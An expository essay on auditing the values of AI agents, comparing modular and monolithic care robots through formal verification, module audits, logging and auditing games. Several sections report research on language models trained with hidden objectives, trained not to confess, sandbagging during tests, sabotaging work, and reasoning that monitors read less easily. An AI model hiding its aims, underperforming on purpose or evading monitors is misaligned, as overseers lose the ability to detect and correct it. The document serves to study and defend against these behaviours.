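Nurses can judge only a sample of a planner's proposals, but if a module consists of explicit rules, software can sometimes check its choice for every combination of inputs. Researchers have produced such proofs for the consequence engine, the guard that simulates each action before the robot takes it. These proofs are probably the best evidence so far for keeping moral reasoning in a separate module.

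### What a model checker proved about the consequence engine

Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine's choices as logical rules and ran them through a model checker, which follows every path a program can take and reports any that violates a stated property. Ordinary testing runs a program only on selected cases.

For their most general result, they ran the engine without any particular environment. The checker offered it four abstract actions. Each could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16 possible predictions per action, and 16⁴ = 65,536 for the four actions together. In all of them, the following holds:

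$$\Box\Big(\mathrm{sel}(a_1) \wedge \mathrm{out}(a_1, \text{human in hole}) \rightarrow \bigwedge_{i=2}^{4} \mathrm{out}(a_i, \text{human in hole})\Big)$$

The box means "always". The engine does not select an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole unless it predicts the same for every other action. Under a similar property, the engine does not send the robot into the hole unless it predicts that every alternative would also do so, put the human in the hole, or put the human in a collision.

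A hospital could ask for a proof of the same kind, such as a proof that the robot calls the doctor about a refused dose only if it predicts serious harm from every action that accepts the refusal. The proof would cover combinations that no nurse had thought to stage. It would still hold if the world model changed, because it covers any predictions the engine might receive. Dennis and Fisher see it as an advantage of modular design that engineers can verify the ethical reasoning separately from the accuracy of its evidence. They describe a similar result for ETHAN, an agent that chose between plans for unmanned aircraft in exceptional circumstances. The model checker confirmed that ETHAN picked a plan that broke an ethical principle only when all the other plans were worse.

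### What the proofs leave open

A proof that takes predictions as given can't show what happens to people, so Dennis and colleagues also placed the engine in a simulated world, a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two "humans" had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The team then proved the narrower claim that if the robot believes a person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that person, the person never falls in.

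They also used another tool to calculate probabilities. One person never fell into the hole, and the other did in about 72% of cases. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the robot had no safe path to the person who fell. It had no safe path because its first move always took it to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and it couldn't reach that person from there. The engine simulates one action at a time, so it can't detect that a harmless move now will rule out a rescue later. A care robot with the same limitation might use up its permitted reminders on vitamins and have none left when the patient refuses a heart drug.

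The proofs support even fewer conclusions about the physical robots, which ran a Python program that added up weighted terms. Dennis and colleagues verified a simpler reconstruction in Java. A physical robot sometimes saved neither of two people because it changed course halfway, which can't happen on a grid where the robot reaches any square in one step.

In *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues narrowed the gap between the verified program and the one that runs. They wrote the ethical module as explicit rules in Python and built a translator that passes the same code to the model checker. They then verified that the module obeys Asimov's laws and tested the system on real robots. They still rely on some assumptions about the world, such as the one in their supplement that distances from danger can be put in a consistent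 order.

Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can show that an agent will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world. They claim only to show that it acts for the right reasons, meaning that its choice follows from its rules and beliefs. If the perception software reports a nod as consent and the patient then hides the pill, a verified module will reach the wrong verdict even though its reasoning contains no error. The method also needs rules that a checker can work through, so it doesn't extend to a value module built as a reward model.

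### Twenty-five modules, and whether anything used them

A proof about a value module is of little use if no other part of the agent uses the module's output. Chen and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit of whether modules' outputs are used, and found that 18 of 25 cognitive modules computed values that never reached an output. The auditing agents had to cite line numbers for each verdict. They counted a result only if it could change the program's course or the content it returned, which excluded decorative labels on replies.

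The usual tools for finding dead code would miss some of these faults, because the code does run. One "broadcast" method ran when called but contained no instructions. A module named after global workspace theory, an account of consciousness, returned the same score, 0.3867, for 200 different sets of contents. A value module with that fault would run before every action and return the same verdict for a lucid patient and a confused one. A filter was also supposed to pass emergency signals to a "constitution check", but the signals never triggered the check.

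Chen and colleagues tested their reading of the code by intervening on 11 of the 25 modules. For example, they predicted that changing a controller's internal transition values would leave its output identical, and it did. The results did not contradict the code reading for any of the 11 modules. For the other 14, the code reading is the only evidence.

The team also repaired two modules that seemed to contain real but disconnected algorithms, because an audit in which every module failed would be uninformative. The planner initially could not solve the example in its own documentation. Four corrections raised its success rate on 36 tasks from 0.028 to 0.639. The team reported that it had wrongly predicted these would be enough, and a fifth correction raised the rate to 1.000. The controller computed an adjustment and then discarded it, and reconnecting the adjustment cut the error from 2.61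 to 1.26. The controller result is weaker because it comes from a single training run on a task chosen to suit the mechanism.

Repair was not always possible. The causal reasoning module identified the direction of cause and effect no better than chance, and it had no working method for predicting the effects of an intervention, so reconnecting it would not have helped. A hospital that found its value module had no effect would need to know whether the module was disconnected, which a few corrected lines of code could fix, or did not work at all, which would require a new module.

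Chen and colleagues also tested one module from a second system. The module computed a score for how integrated the system's activity was and included a statistical test to reject scores that pure noise could produce. The test rejected noise correctly when they ran it by itself. In normal operation, however, the program never applied the test, because a lookup table covered only two of four components. As a result, the system classified noise as integrated. A robot's guard could likewise pass every test in isolation but never run in normal operation.

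Even with this addition, the evidence covers little more than one repository.

### Why a perfect replacement can change nothing

Information can be lost between modules even when they are all connected. In *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, Alzahrani (2026) audited ARC-AGENT, a purpose-built agent that invests in ten assets in a simulated market. The market switches between hidden states: rising, stagnant and in crisis. A detector estimates the current state, a controller adjusts the settings, a generator produces scenarios of future returns, a verifier accepts or rejects the scenarios, and an allocator chooses the investments.

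The simulator records the true state, so Alzahrani could replace a module with a perfect version and measure the effect on the Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by volatility. The detector performed poorly and, under some conditions, detected only 7% of crisis periods. Yet giving the generator the true state changed the ratio by just 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.15.

The detector may still matter, because the generator would have lost most of any improvement in it. The generator passed on only 29% of the true difference in average returns between rising markets and crises. When Alzahrani bypassed the generator and gave the allocator scenarios drawn from clean historical data, the ratio rose from 0.47 to 1.14.

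The logic applies to any chain of modules. Let *D*, *G* and *A* be the detector, generator and allocator, and let *D*\* be a perfect detector. For an input *x*,

$$G(D^*(x)) = G(D(x)) \;\Rightarrow\; A(G(D^*(x))) = A(G(D(x)))$$

If the generator's output doesn't change, the investment doesn't either, however bad the original detector was. Alzahrani therefore classes a null result as "unresolved" whenever a later module could have hidden the effect. A replacement that improves the outcome is much more informative, because it identifies at least one bottleneck.

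In the care robot, replacing modules one at a time could clear two faulty modules at once. Suppose the value module gives poor verdicts and the selector ignores them anyway. The share of refusals handled well might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Present selector | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|
| Present value module | 60% | 60% |
| Perfect value module | 60% | 95% |

If the value module and the selector are both faulty, only replacing both with perfect versions reveals the problem. A faulty selector does not use the good verdicts of a perfect value module, and replacing the selector alone does not help because the verdicts it follows are still bad. Alzahrani did not run this combined test for the detector and generator.

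A limited set of available actions can also hide an effect. Perfect knowledge of the market's state was worth 0.07, within the margin of error, when the agent could only switch between two fixed portfolios, but 0.28 when it could hold a different portfolio for each state. Similarly, a robot that can only call the doctor now or in ten minutes will show little response to a change in how much it values autonomy.

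### A missing verifier that nobody would notice

Alzahrani also disabled ARC-AGENT's verifier, and the agent's owner would not have noticed from the outcomes. The Sharpe ratio fell only from 0.56 to 0.55, and the largest loss from a peak shrank slightly. Every investment still met the budget and trading limits, because a different part of the system enforced them.

These averages come from only five simulated markets, and in a separate comparison the agent scored 0.41 without its verifier. The results varied too much between markets to tell from either figure what the verifier contributes. An auditor may therefore be unable to tell from ordinary results whether a check is working. If the robot's selector proposes a threat once a year, the hospital learns almost nothing about its guard from eleven months without a problem. Someone has to give the guard a threatening sentence and see whether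 it blocks it.

### How far these findings apply to values

Neither system had a value module, so their figures of 18 in 25 and 29% don't show how often value modules fail. ARC-AGENT also contained no language model, and the paper's author built it.

The same kinds of failure should occur in agents with a value module, though. A discarded result has no effect, whether it encodes a market forecast or a patient's right to refuse. Masking comes from the order of the modules, not their content. If anything, it seems more likely with values, since a robot's selector receives data about the patient directly and may have learned to choose without the value module's verdict.

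Perfect replacement is harder to apply to a value module, because nobody can supply one that everyone agrees is correct, whereas a simulator can supply the true state of a market. An auditor can still test whether stored values affect behaviour by choosing a value module that differs from the present one in a known way, working out what the robot should do differently, and then installing it.

### The records an auditor needs

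To run such a test, or to investigate a complaint, the auditor has to reconstruct individual decisions. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five questions that an agent's records must be able to answer. For the care robot, they might require the following:

| Question | What the robot would have to record |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The exact words or call, with the time and recipient |
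| In what context? | Earlier proposals, vetoes, retries and approvals |
| Did it comply with the rules? | Every fact that a rule mentions |
| Who or what was responsible? | The chain from the person or module that started the action to the one that carried it out |
| Can the record be trusted? | Protection against later changes |

Context is easy to neglect. If a log contains only the robot's final sentence, a reader can't tell whether a polite reminder was the robot's first proposal or its fiftieth, after 49 vetoes.

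Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a fact that no relevant log entry records, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied. Suppose the robot must ask for a patient's reasons before calling the doctor, but the log has no field for questions. However many calls the hospital logs, it can't use those records to tell whether any of them broke the rule. Designers therefore have to write the rules before they settle the format of the log.

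The paper grades protection against tampering in four levels, from weakest to strongest: none, logs that only allow additions, entries linked by cryptographic fingerprints, and digital signatures. Even the strongest level can add little delay. One program that checks an agent's requests to outside software and signs a record of each added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless requests.

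However, Nian and colleagues built the tools they tested, and they have not yet fully audited any one system. Their framework also covers only rules that a machine can check, so it could verify that the robot asked before calling but not that it asked respectfully.

A signature proves that nobody has changed an entry since the program wrote it, but not that the entry describes what caused the action. An entry can fail to describe the cause without any dishonesty, as ARC-AGENT shows. Its log certifies that the allocator's solution is optimal, but the program then trims and rescales that solution before investing, so the certificate doesn't cover the portfolio the agent holds. The robot's log should likewise record both the sentence its selector proposed and the one the robot spoke.

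Auditing an agent's values requires a more detailed log than investigating its outward actions. The log should include the version of the stored values, the scores or verdict sent to the selector, the selection rule and the guard's decision. To replay a case with one value changed, the auditor also needs the original observations, the version of every module and the seed of any random-number generator.

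### A test for a value module

The nearest thing to a working example is the shell game experiment by Vanderelst and Winfield. Their assistant robot scored each action by its predicted result for the human player, $q_h$, and for itself, $q_r$. They ran the same code three times over, changing only the line that set which quantity the robot maximized:

$$q = q_h \qquad\qquad q = q_r \qquad\qquad q = -q_h$$

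Anyone reading these lines could predict that the robot would be helpful in one case, selfish in another and hostile in the third. It behaved as predicted, which is good evidence that the evaluation controlled its actions. But the layer directly enforced the action it rated highest, so there was no separate selector that could have chosen a different one. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a more natural candidate for such a test, a simulated elder-care robot whose designers can tune its stored character.

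For the refused medicine, the prediction can be exact. Take the invented scores from earlier, give welfare and task a weight of 1, and let *a* be the weight on autonomy. The totals are

$$\text{accept} = 2a - 1, \qquad \text{remind} = 1, \qquad \text{notify} = 4 - 2a$$

A robot that follows the weighted sum should call the doctor when *a* is below 1.25 and accept the refusal when it is above. An auditor could try weights from 0 to 3 and look for the switch. If the selector had also learned a preference for calling, worth an extra *b* points, the switch would move to

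$$a = 1.25 + \frac{b}{4}$$

A switch at 1.75 would therefore suggest a hidden preference worth 2 points, equal to the task score for calling the doctor. A test that compared only weights of 1 and 2 would miss the preference, because the robot would still change from calling to accepting between those weights, as predicted.

Other possible explanations have to be ruled out as well. Zhao, Yue and Wang (2026), in *Task-Conditional Faithfulness Auditing of Multimodal LLMs for Grid Diagnosis*, tested which inputs language models rely on when they diagnose faults in power grids. They paired each removal of evidence with a sham edit, which altered the formatting in the same way but kept the evidence. They also included cases in which the removal ought to have an effect, to confirm that the method could detect one. With these controls added, the test of the care robot would run as follows:

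1. Choose recorded cases, and write down for each one what the robot should do before and after the change. Include cases that the change should not affect, such as a patient who takes the pill willingly.
2. Replay each case with one value changed and everything else the same. Record every message between the modules as well as the final action.
3. Make a sham edit, such as rewording the value's description without altering its meaning, and replay the cases again.
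4. Give the selector a different verdict by hand, and give the guard an action it should block, to check that both respond.

The messages show where an effect disappears:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The action changes as predicted, and the sham edit has no effect | The stored value influences these decisions |
| The verdict changes but the selector's proposal doesn't | The selector ignores the verdict, or its options are too similar |
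| The proposal changes but the final action doesn't | The guard blocks or replaces it |
| The verdict doesn't change | The reasoning module doesn't read the value, or another value outweighs it |
| Unrelated cases change too | A side effect, or information leaking between modules |
| The sham edit also changes the action | The robot is reacting to wording or format |

The auditor should check the details of an action as well as its type. With a lower weight on autonomy, the robot might still give a reminder but make it more insistent. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) examines an agent's choice of tool separately from the details it passes to the tool. The method in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) may help trace unexpected effects. It matches events in one module with later changes in others, and records the direction and delay.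 Because it works partly from ordinary activity, it is better for suggesting where to intervene than for replacing the intervention.

A successful test still covers only the cases in it. If 300 independent replays all go as predicted, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, since at that rate all 300 would succeed about 5% of the time. That is weak assurance for a guard that must never let a threat through, so a model checker would be better wherever the rules are explicit enough to use one.

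A selector trained under one set of values may never have received the verdicts that a changed value module sends, so its test results need careful interpretation. If it behaves erratically, the auditor has found a problem, because the hospital can't safely correct the robot by editing its values. But the selector might still follow the verdicts in everyday use. The auditor can check this by making small changes to the value module that keep the verdicts within the range seen in training.

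## Whether modular agents are easier to audit than a single trained model

All these tests require a value module that the auditor can change. A monolithic robot has none, so its auditor has to infer its values from its behaviour, its written reasoning and its internal activity. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well this works. In these games, one team trains a fault into a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

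### Searching a model for a hidden aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the features of a reply that reward models overrate, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden aim. With so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. One method from the 2025 paper has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information it has learned to withhold as an assistant.

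People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built an automated investigator, a language-model agent that can chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal representations. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the investigator found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its early ideas, and combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. Searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals were both key to success, but a hospital that buys a robot built on a commercial model would probably get neither kind of access. Anthropic developed the investigator on this game, so its success rates may be inflated.

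Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, also called AuditBench, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and each given extra training not to confess. An automated investigator examines a model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied passages for the audited model to continue. The average across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession.

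Tools that work on a model's internals had mixed results. A sparse autoencoder breaks internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. On one model with a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation, it raised the investigator's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. But pushing the models' internal activity towards "honesty" lowered overall success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an improved version of this method that found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours, but only in models trained on written descriptions of those behaviours, which are the easier half of the benchmark.

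*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small set of add-on weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. The researchers trained the add-on on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, then attached it to unfamiliar ones. An investigator with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs on AuditBench, one percentage point above the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' results. A replica of the model with the hidden aim described 16 of its 52 habits with the add-on and two without it. One of the 16 was a habit it had picked up without being directly trained in it. The add-on never revealed the aim behind the habits. An auditor might likewise learn that a care robot rushes certain patients but not that it does so to meet a delivery target.

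### Testing how readily a model learns a suspected fault

An auditor who suspects a particular fault can use a different method. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model briefly on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while letting only a fraction *p* of its trainable weights change. They then compare the result with training that changes all of them:

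$$R = \frac{e(M_{T,p})}{e(M_{T,1})}$$

Here *e* is a measure of how strongly the model shows the behaviour after *T* steps of training. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need fewer weights to show it openly, so its *R* should be higher.

One test used a version of the language model Qwen that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the weights trainable, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour. *R* was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were based on.

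The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the fault. If nurses suspected that the care robot was calling doctors in order to end visits early, they could test for this without finding out which patients it happens with. But someone still has to think of the fault, and *R* means little without a comparison model or behaviour. Kane and colleagues chose AuditBench models that showed their behaviour clearly, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

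### How often auditors accuse a sound model

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the benchmark's success rates don't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a sound model. A hospital needs both rates, because an auditor could find every faulty robot by flagging all of them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most discouraging evidence. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test. The team also gave some of the five odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. In 160 person-hours, the auditors classified one model correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly accused all three that were not sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5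 right on average.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a much better result. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two sound versions. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and one researcher used these to identify all five correctly within two hours. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. The agent's summary exposed only one of them. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence disappeared when it averaged thousands of conversations. A hospital that reviewed only its robot's monthly scores could miss a few serious violations in the same way.

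Shenoy and colleagues also tried their add-on on Taylor and colleagues' two sandbagging models. The models reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't sandbag. Such a response is therefore some evidence that a model sandbags, but weak evidence. If 5% of models sandbagged, one such response would raise the probability that a particular model did from 5% to about 10%.

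### What written reasoning and internal representations reveal

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, one saboteur's reasoning openly mentioned a hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic. If the care robot wrote "calling the doctor will finish this visit", a nurse would have a clue about why it called that the call alone doesn't give.

This evidence may weaken as models improve. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reports a substantial decrease in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, meaning how well someone reading the model's written reasoning can tell what it is doing. For most output lengths, monitorability was significantly lower than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

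OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests that instructed the model to do so, and OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. So Astra may behave better while giving auditors less evidence of why it does. A modular robot whose reasoning module is a language model has the same problem, because an update to that model could make its explanations less informative without changing any interface.

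Internal representations are a second source of evidence. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use a tool called the Jacobian lens to find a set of representations that a model can report and use in deliberate reasoning. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures the average effect of internal activity on the model's later output across many contexts, and so identifies the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". If the lens showed "late" and "schedule" whenever the robot called a doctor, an auditor would have reason to suspect the delivery target, even if the robot never used those words.

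But most of a model's processing happens outside this set, so a preference could affect the robot's actions without appearing in it. An average across contexts also doesn't show what caused the robot to call about this patient. To show that, the auditor would have to replay the case with the representation changed and see whether the robot still called.

### Why the published figures can't settle the comparison

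None of these audits, nor the two module audits described earlier, tests the same fault in both a modular and a monolithic agent, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The 58.0% on AuditBench is the share of runs in which at least one of ten guesses was right. Chen and colleagues' 18 in 25 is the share of modules in one program whose results never reached an output, which measures how many parts were faulty rather than how many faults the auditors found.

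Auditors of modular agents and of single trained models also start with different knowledge. Someone who knew AuditBench's list of 14 behaviours and named ten of them at random would succeed 71% of the time, more often than the investigator with its best tool. The investigator does worse because it has to think of the behaviours itself. An auditor of a modular robot starts with a list of named values and a diagram of the parts, so a higher success rate might only mean that the task was easier.

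The faults also differ in how hard they are to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, whereas the faults in Chen and colleagues' modules were accidental and nobody had tried to hide them. A model checker's proof covers every combination of inputs but only one stated property, so it has no detection rate.

### The two designs on four questions

For now, we can only compare what an auditor could do with each kind of robot. The table lists modular robots with written values separately from those whose value module is a reward model.

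| Question | Monolithic | Modular, written values | Modular, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which values does it have? | Search its behaviour, reasoning and internals | Read the module, then search the selector | Probe the module, then search the selector |
| Do they drive its actions? | Alter its weights or internal activity | Edit one value and replay cases | Replace the reward model and replay cases |
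| Why did it make one bad decision? | Read its reasoning and outward actions | Read the messages between modules | Read the scores, which lack reasons |
| Did a correction work? | Retest widely | Compare versions, replay cases and sometimes prove a property | Retest the module and the whole robot |

Written values have an advantage on the first question, because a nurse can read them in minutes, while an automated investigator often fails to find the values of a monolithic model. But reading them reveals only the declared values. The selector may have learned to prefer short visits, and the auditor has to search for that preference much as they would in a monolithic model. The search should still be easier, since the auditor can work out what the selector ought to do with each verdict and look for departures. Developers can also publish the values they intend a monolithic model to have, which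 gives its auditor something to test against, but no part of the model has to use that document.

The advantage is probably larger on the second question. An auditor who edits a stored value can predict the effect. For example, they can calculate the weight on autonomy at which the robot should switch from calling the doctor to accepting the refusal. Altering a trained network's internal activity may change more than the auditor intends, as when honesty steering produced false confessions. A reward model falls in between. The auditor can replace it with one that favours different choices, but usually can't change only how it scores autonomy.

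The two designs are more evenly matched on the third question. An auditor can have a complete record of a robot's outward actions, including any blocked attempts, retries and approvals, without modules. Modules add a record of the verdict, so the auditor can tell whether the robot misjudged the refusal or judged it correctly and ignored the result. But they also lengthen the chain of responsibility, and sometimes the fault lies in how two modules work together rather than in either one alone.

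On the fourth question, the evidence is more favourable to monolithic models than their detection rates suggest. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task in every sandbagging model, although the auditors had trouble telling which models were sandbagging. Training on demonstrations of other tasks did not restore it. A developer may therefore be able to correct how a monolithic robot responds when someone refuses heart drugs without knowing exactly what was wrong, but would then have to check separately how it responds when someone refuses antibiotics.

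Asking the robot whether the correction worked would be a poor check. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their models extra training that made them confess much less often, but the models still showed the hidden behaviours. A retrained care robot might learn to give the right answer about refusals while continuing to override them. With written values, the hospital can at least confirm that the rule has changed before testing whether the robot follows it.

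### Readable records without modules

Much of this advantage comes from being able to read the values, not from keeping them in a separate module. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on how much the format of the evidence matters by itself. In one experiment, the researchers changed five documented behaviours in each working program so that all the existing tests still passed. One change made a scoring program accept answers that were merely similar to the correct one. Language models then looked for the changes.

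Some auditors received only the original files, while others also received a graph that grouped the evidence by behaviour and linked each item to its source. With the graph, two of GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores rose, from 0.428 to 0.570 and from 0.464 to 0.671, and the third stayed at 0.598. RepoGraph, a different way of organizing the same software, lowered all three. The format can therefore improve an auditor's results considerably or make them worse.

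The test concerned software rather than moral values, and its auditors were language models. Still, it suggests that comparing a well-documented modular robot with an undocumented monolithic one would be unfair. Developers could train a monolithic robot to fill in the same log fields, such as the values it considered and the action it chose. The entries in either robot's log might not describe what caused the action.

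### An experiment that would separate the two effects

A fair test needs at least four versions of the care robot, all for the same simulated ward:

| | Opaque | Readable |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | One network, with a log of its outward actions | One network that also fills in named fields for values, verdict and action |
| Modular | A reward model and hidden vectors between modules | Written values and named messages between modules |

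Let *J* be the share of faulty robots that auditors identify minus the share of sound robots they wrongly accuse. An auditor who accuses every robot scores zero. The average effect of modularity is then

$$\tfrac12\big[(J_{\text{mod, read}} - J_{\text{mono, read}}) + (J_{\text{mod, opaque}} - J_{\text{mono, opaque}})\big]$$

In an invented example, the monolithic robots score 0.20 when opaque and 0.50 when readable, and the modular ones score 0.25 and 0.60. On average, modularity raises the score by 0.075 and readability raises it by 0.325. Researchers who compared only the readable modular robot with the opaque monolithic one would find a difference of 0.40 and might attribute all of it to modularity.

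The planted fault could be that the robot overrides refusals when it is running late. Every faulty robot should do this in the same cases and equally often, and all the robots should deliver medicine equally well. The fault should not always be in the written values, because auditors of the readable modular robot would then only have to read it there. Some modular robots should have it in the selector, and others in the software that decides what counts as a refusal. A few should have sound written values that don't affect the selector's choices, to test whether a reassuring document makes auditors less careful.

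Some of the sound robots should have odd but harmless habits, like Taylor and colleagues' models. The auditors should not know how many robots are faulty. They should have equal access to weights, logs and replays, and equal time, including the time they spend learning how a robot is built. Taylor and colleagues' criteria for success would work here. Their auditors had to be at least 90% confident that a faulty model was faulty and no more than 50% confident that a sound one was faulty, and had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

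The researchers should also measure:

- the time until the auditors correctly identify the fault;
- whether they can say which value and which part of the robot caused one particular override;
- whether they can distinguish a real correction from one that only changes the robot's explanations;
- the share of the hospital's rules for which the log shows whether the robot complied, a measure that Nian and colleagues propose.

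The experiment would need about 95 faulty robots of each version, or 380 in all, to reliably detect a rise in success from 40% to 60%. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had 32 person-hours per model in their first phase. At that rate, the experiment would take about 12,000 person-hours, not counting any robots without faults. At Treutlein and colleagues' pace, with an automated agent preparing the evidence, it would take about 150. Running the same auditor repeatedly on a few robots is no substitute, because the result might depend on those particular faults.

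Automated auditors could therefore carry out most of the audits, with people auditing a smaller sample to check that their results are similar. If the modular robots were easier to audit even when both designs had readable records and the fault lay outside the value module, that would be strong evidence that modularity itself helps. If they were easier to audit only when the fault was in the written values, a hospital would have good reason to ask for written values, but it would still need to audit the selector as thoroughly as a monolithic robot.
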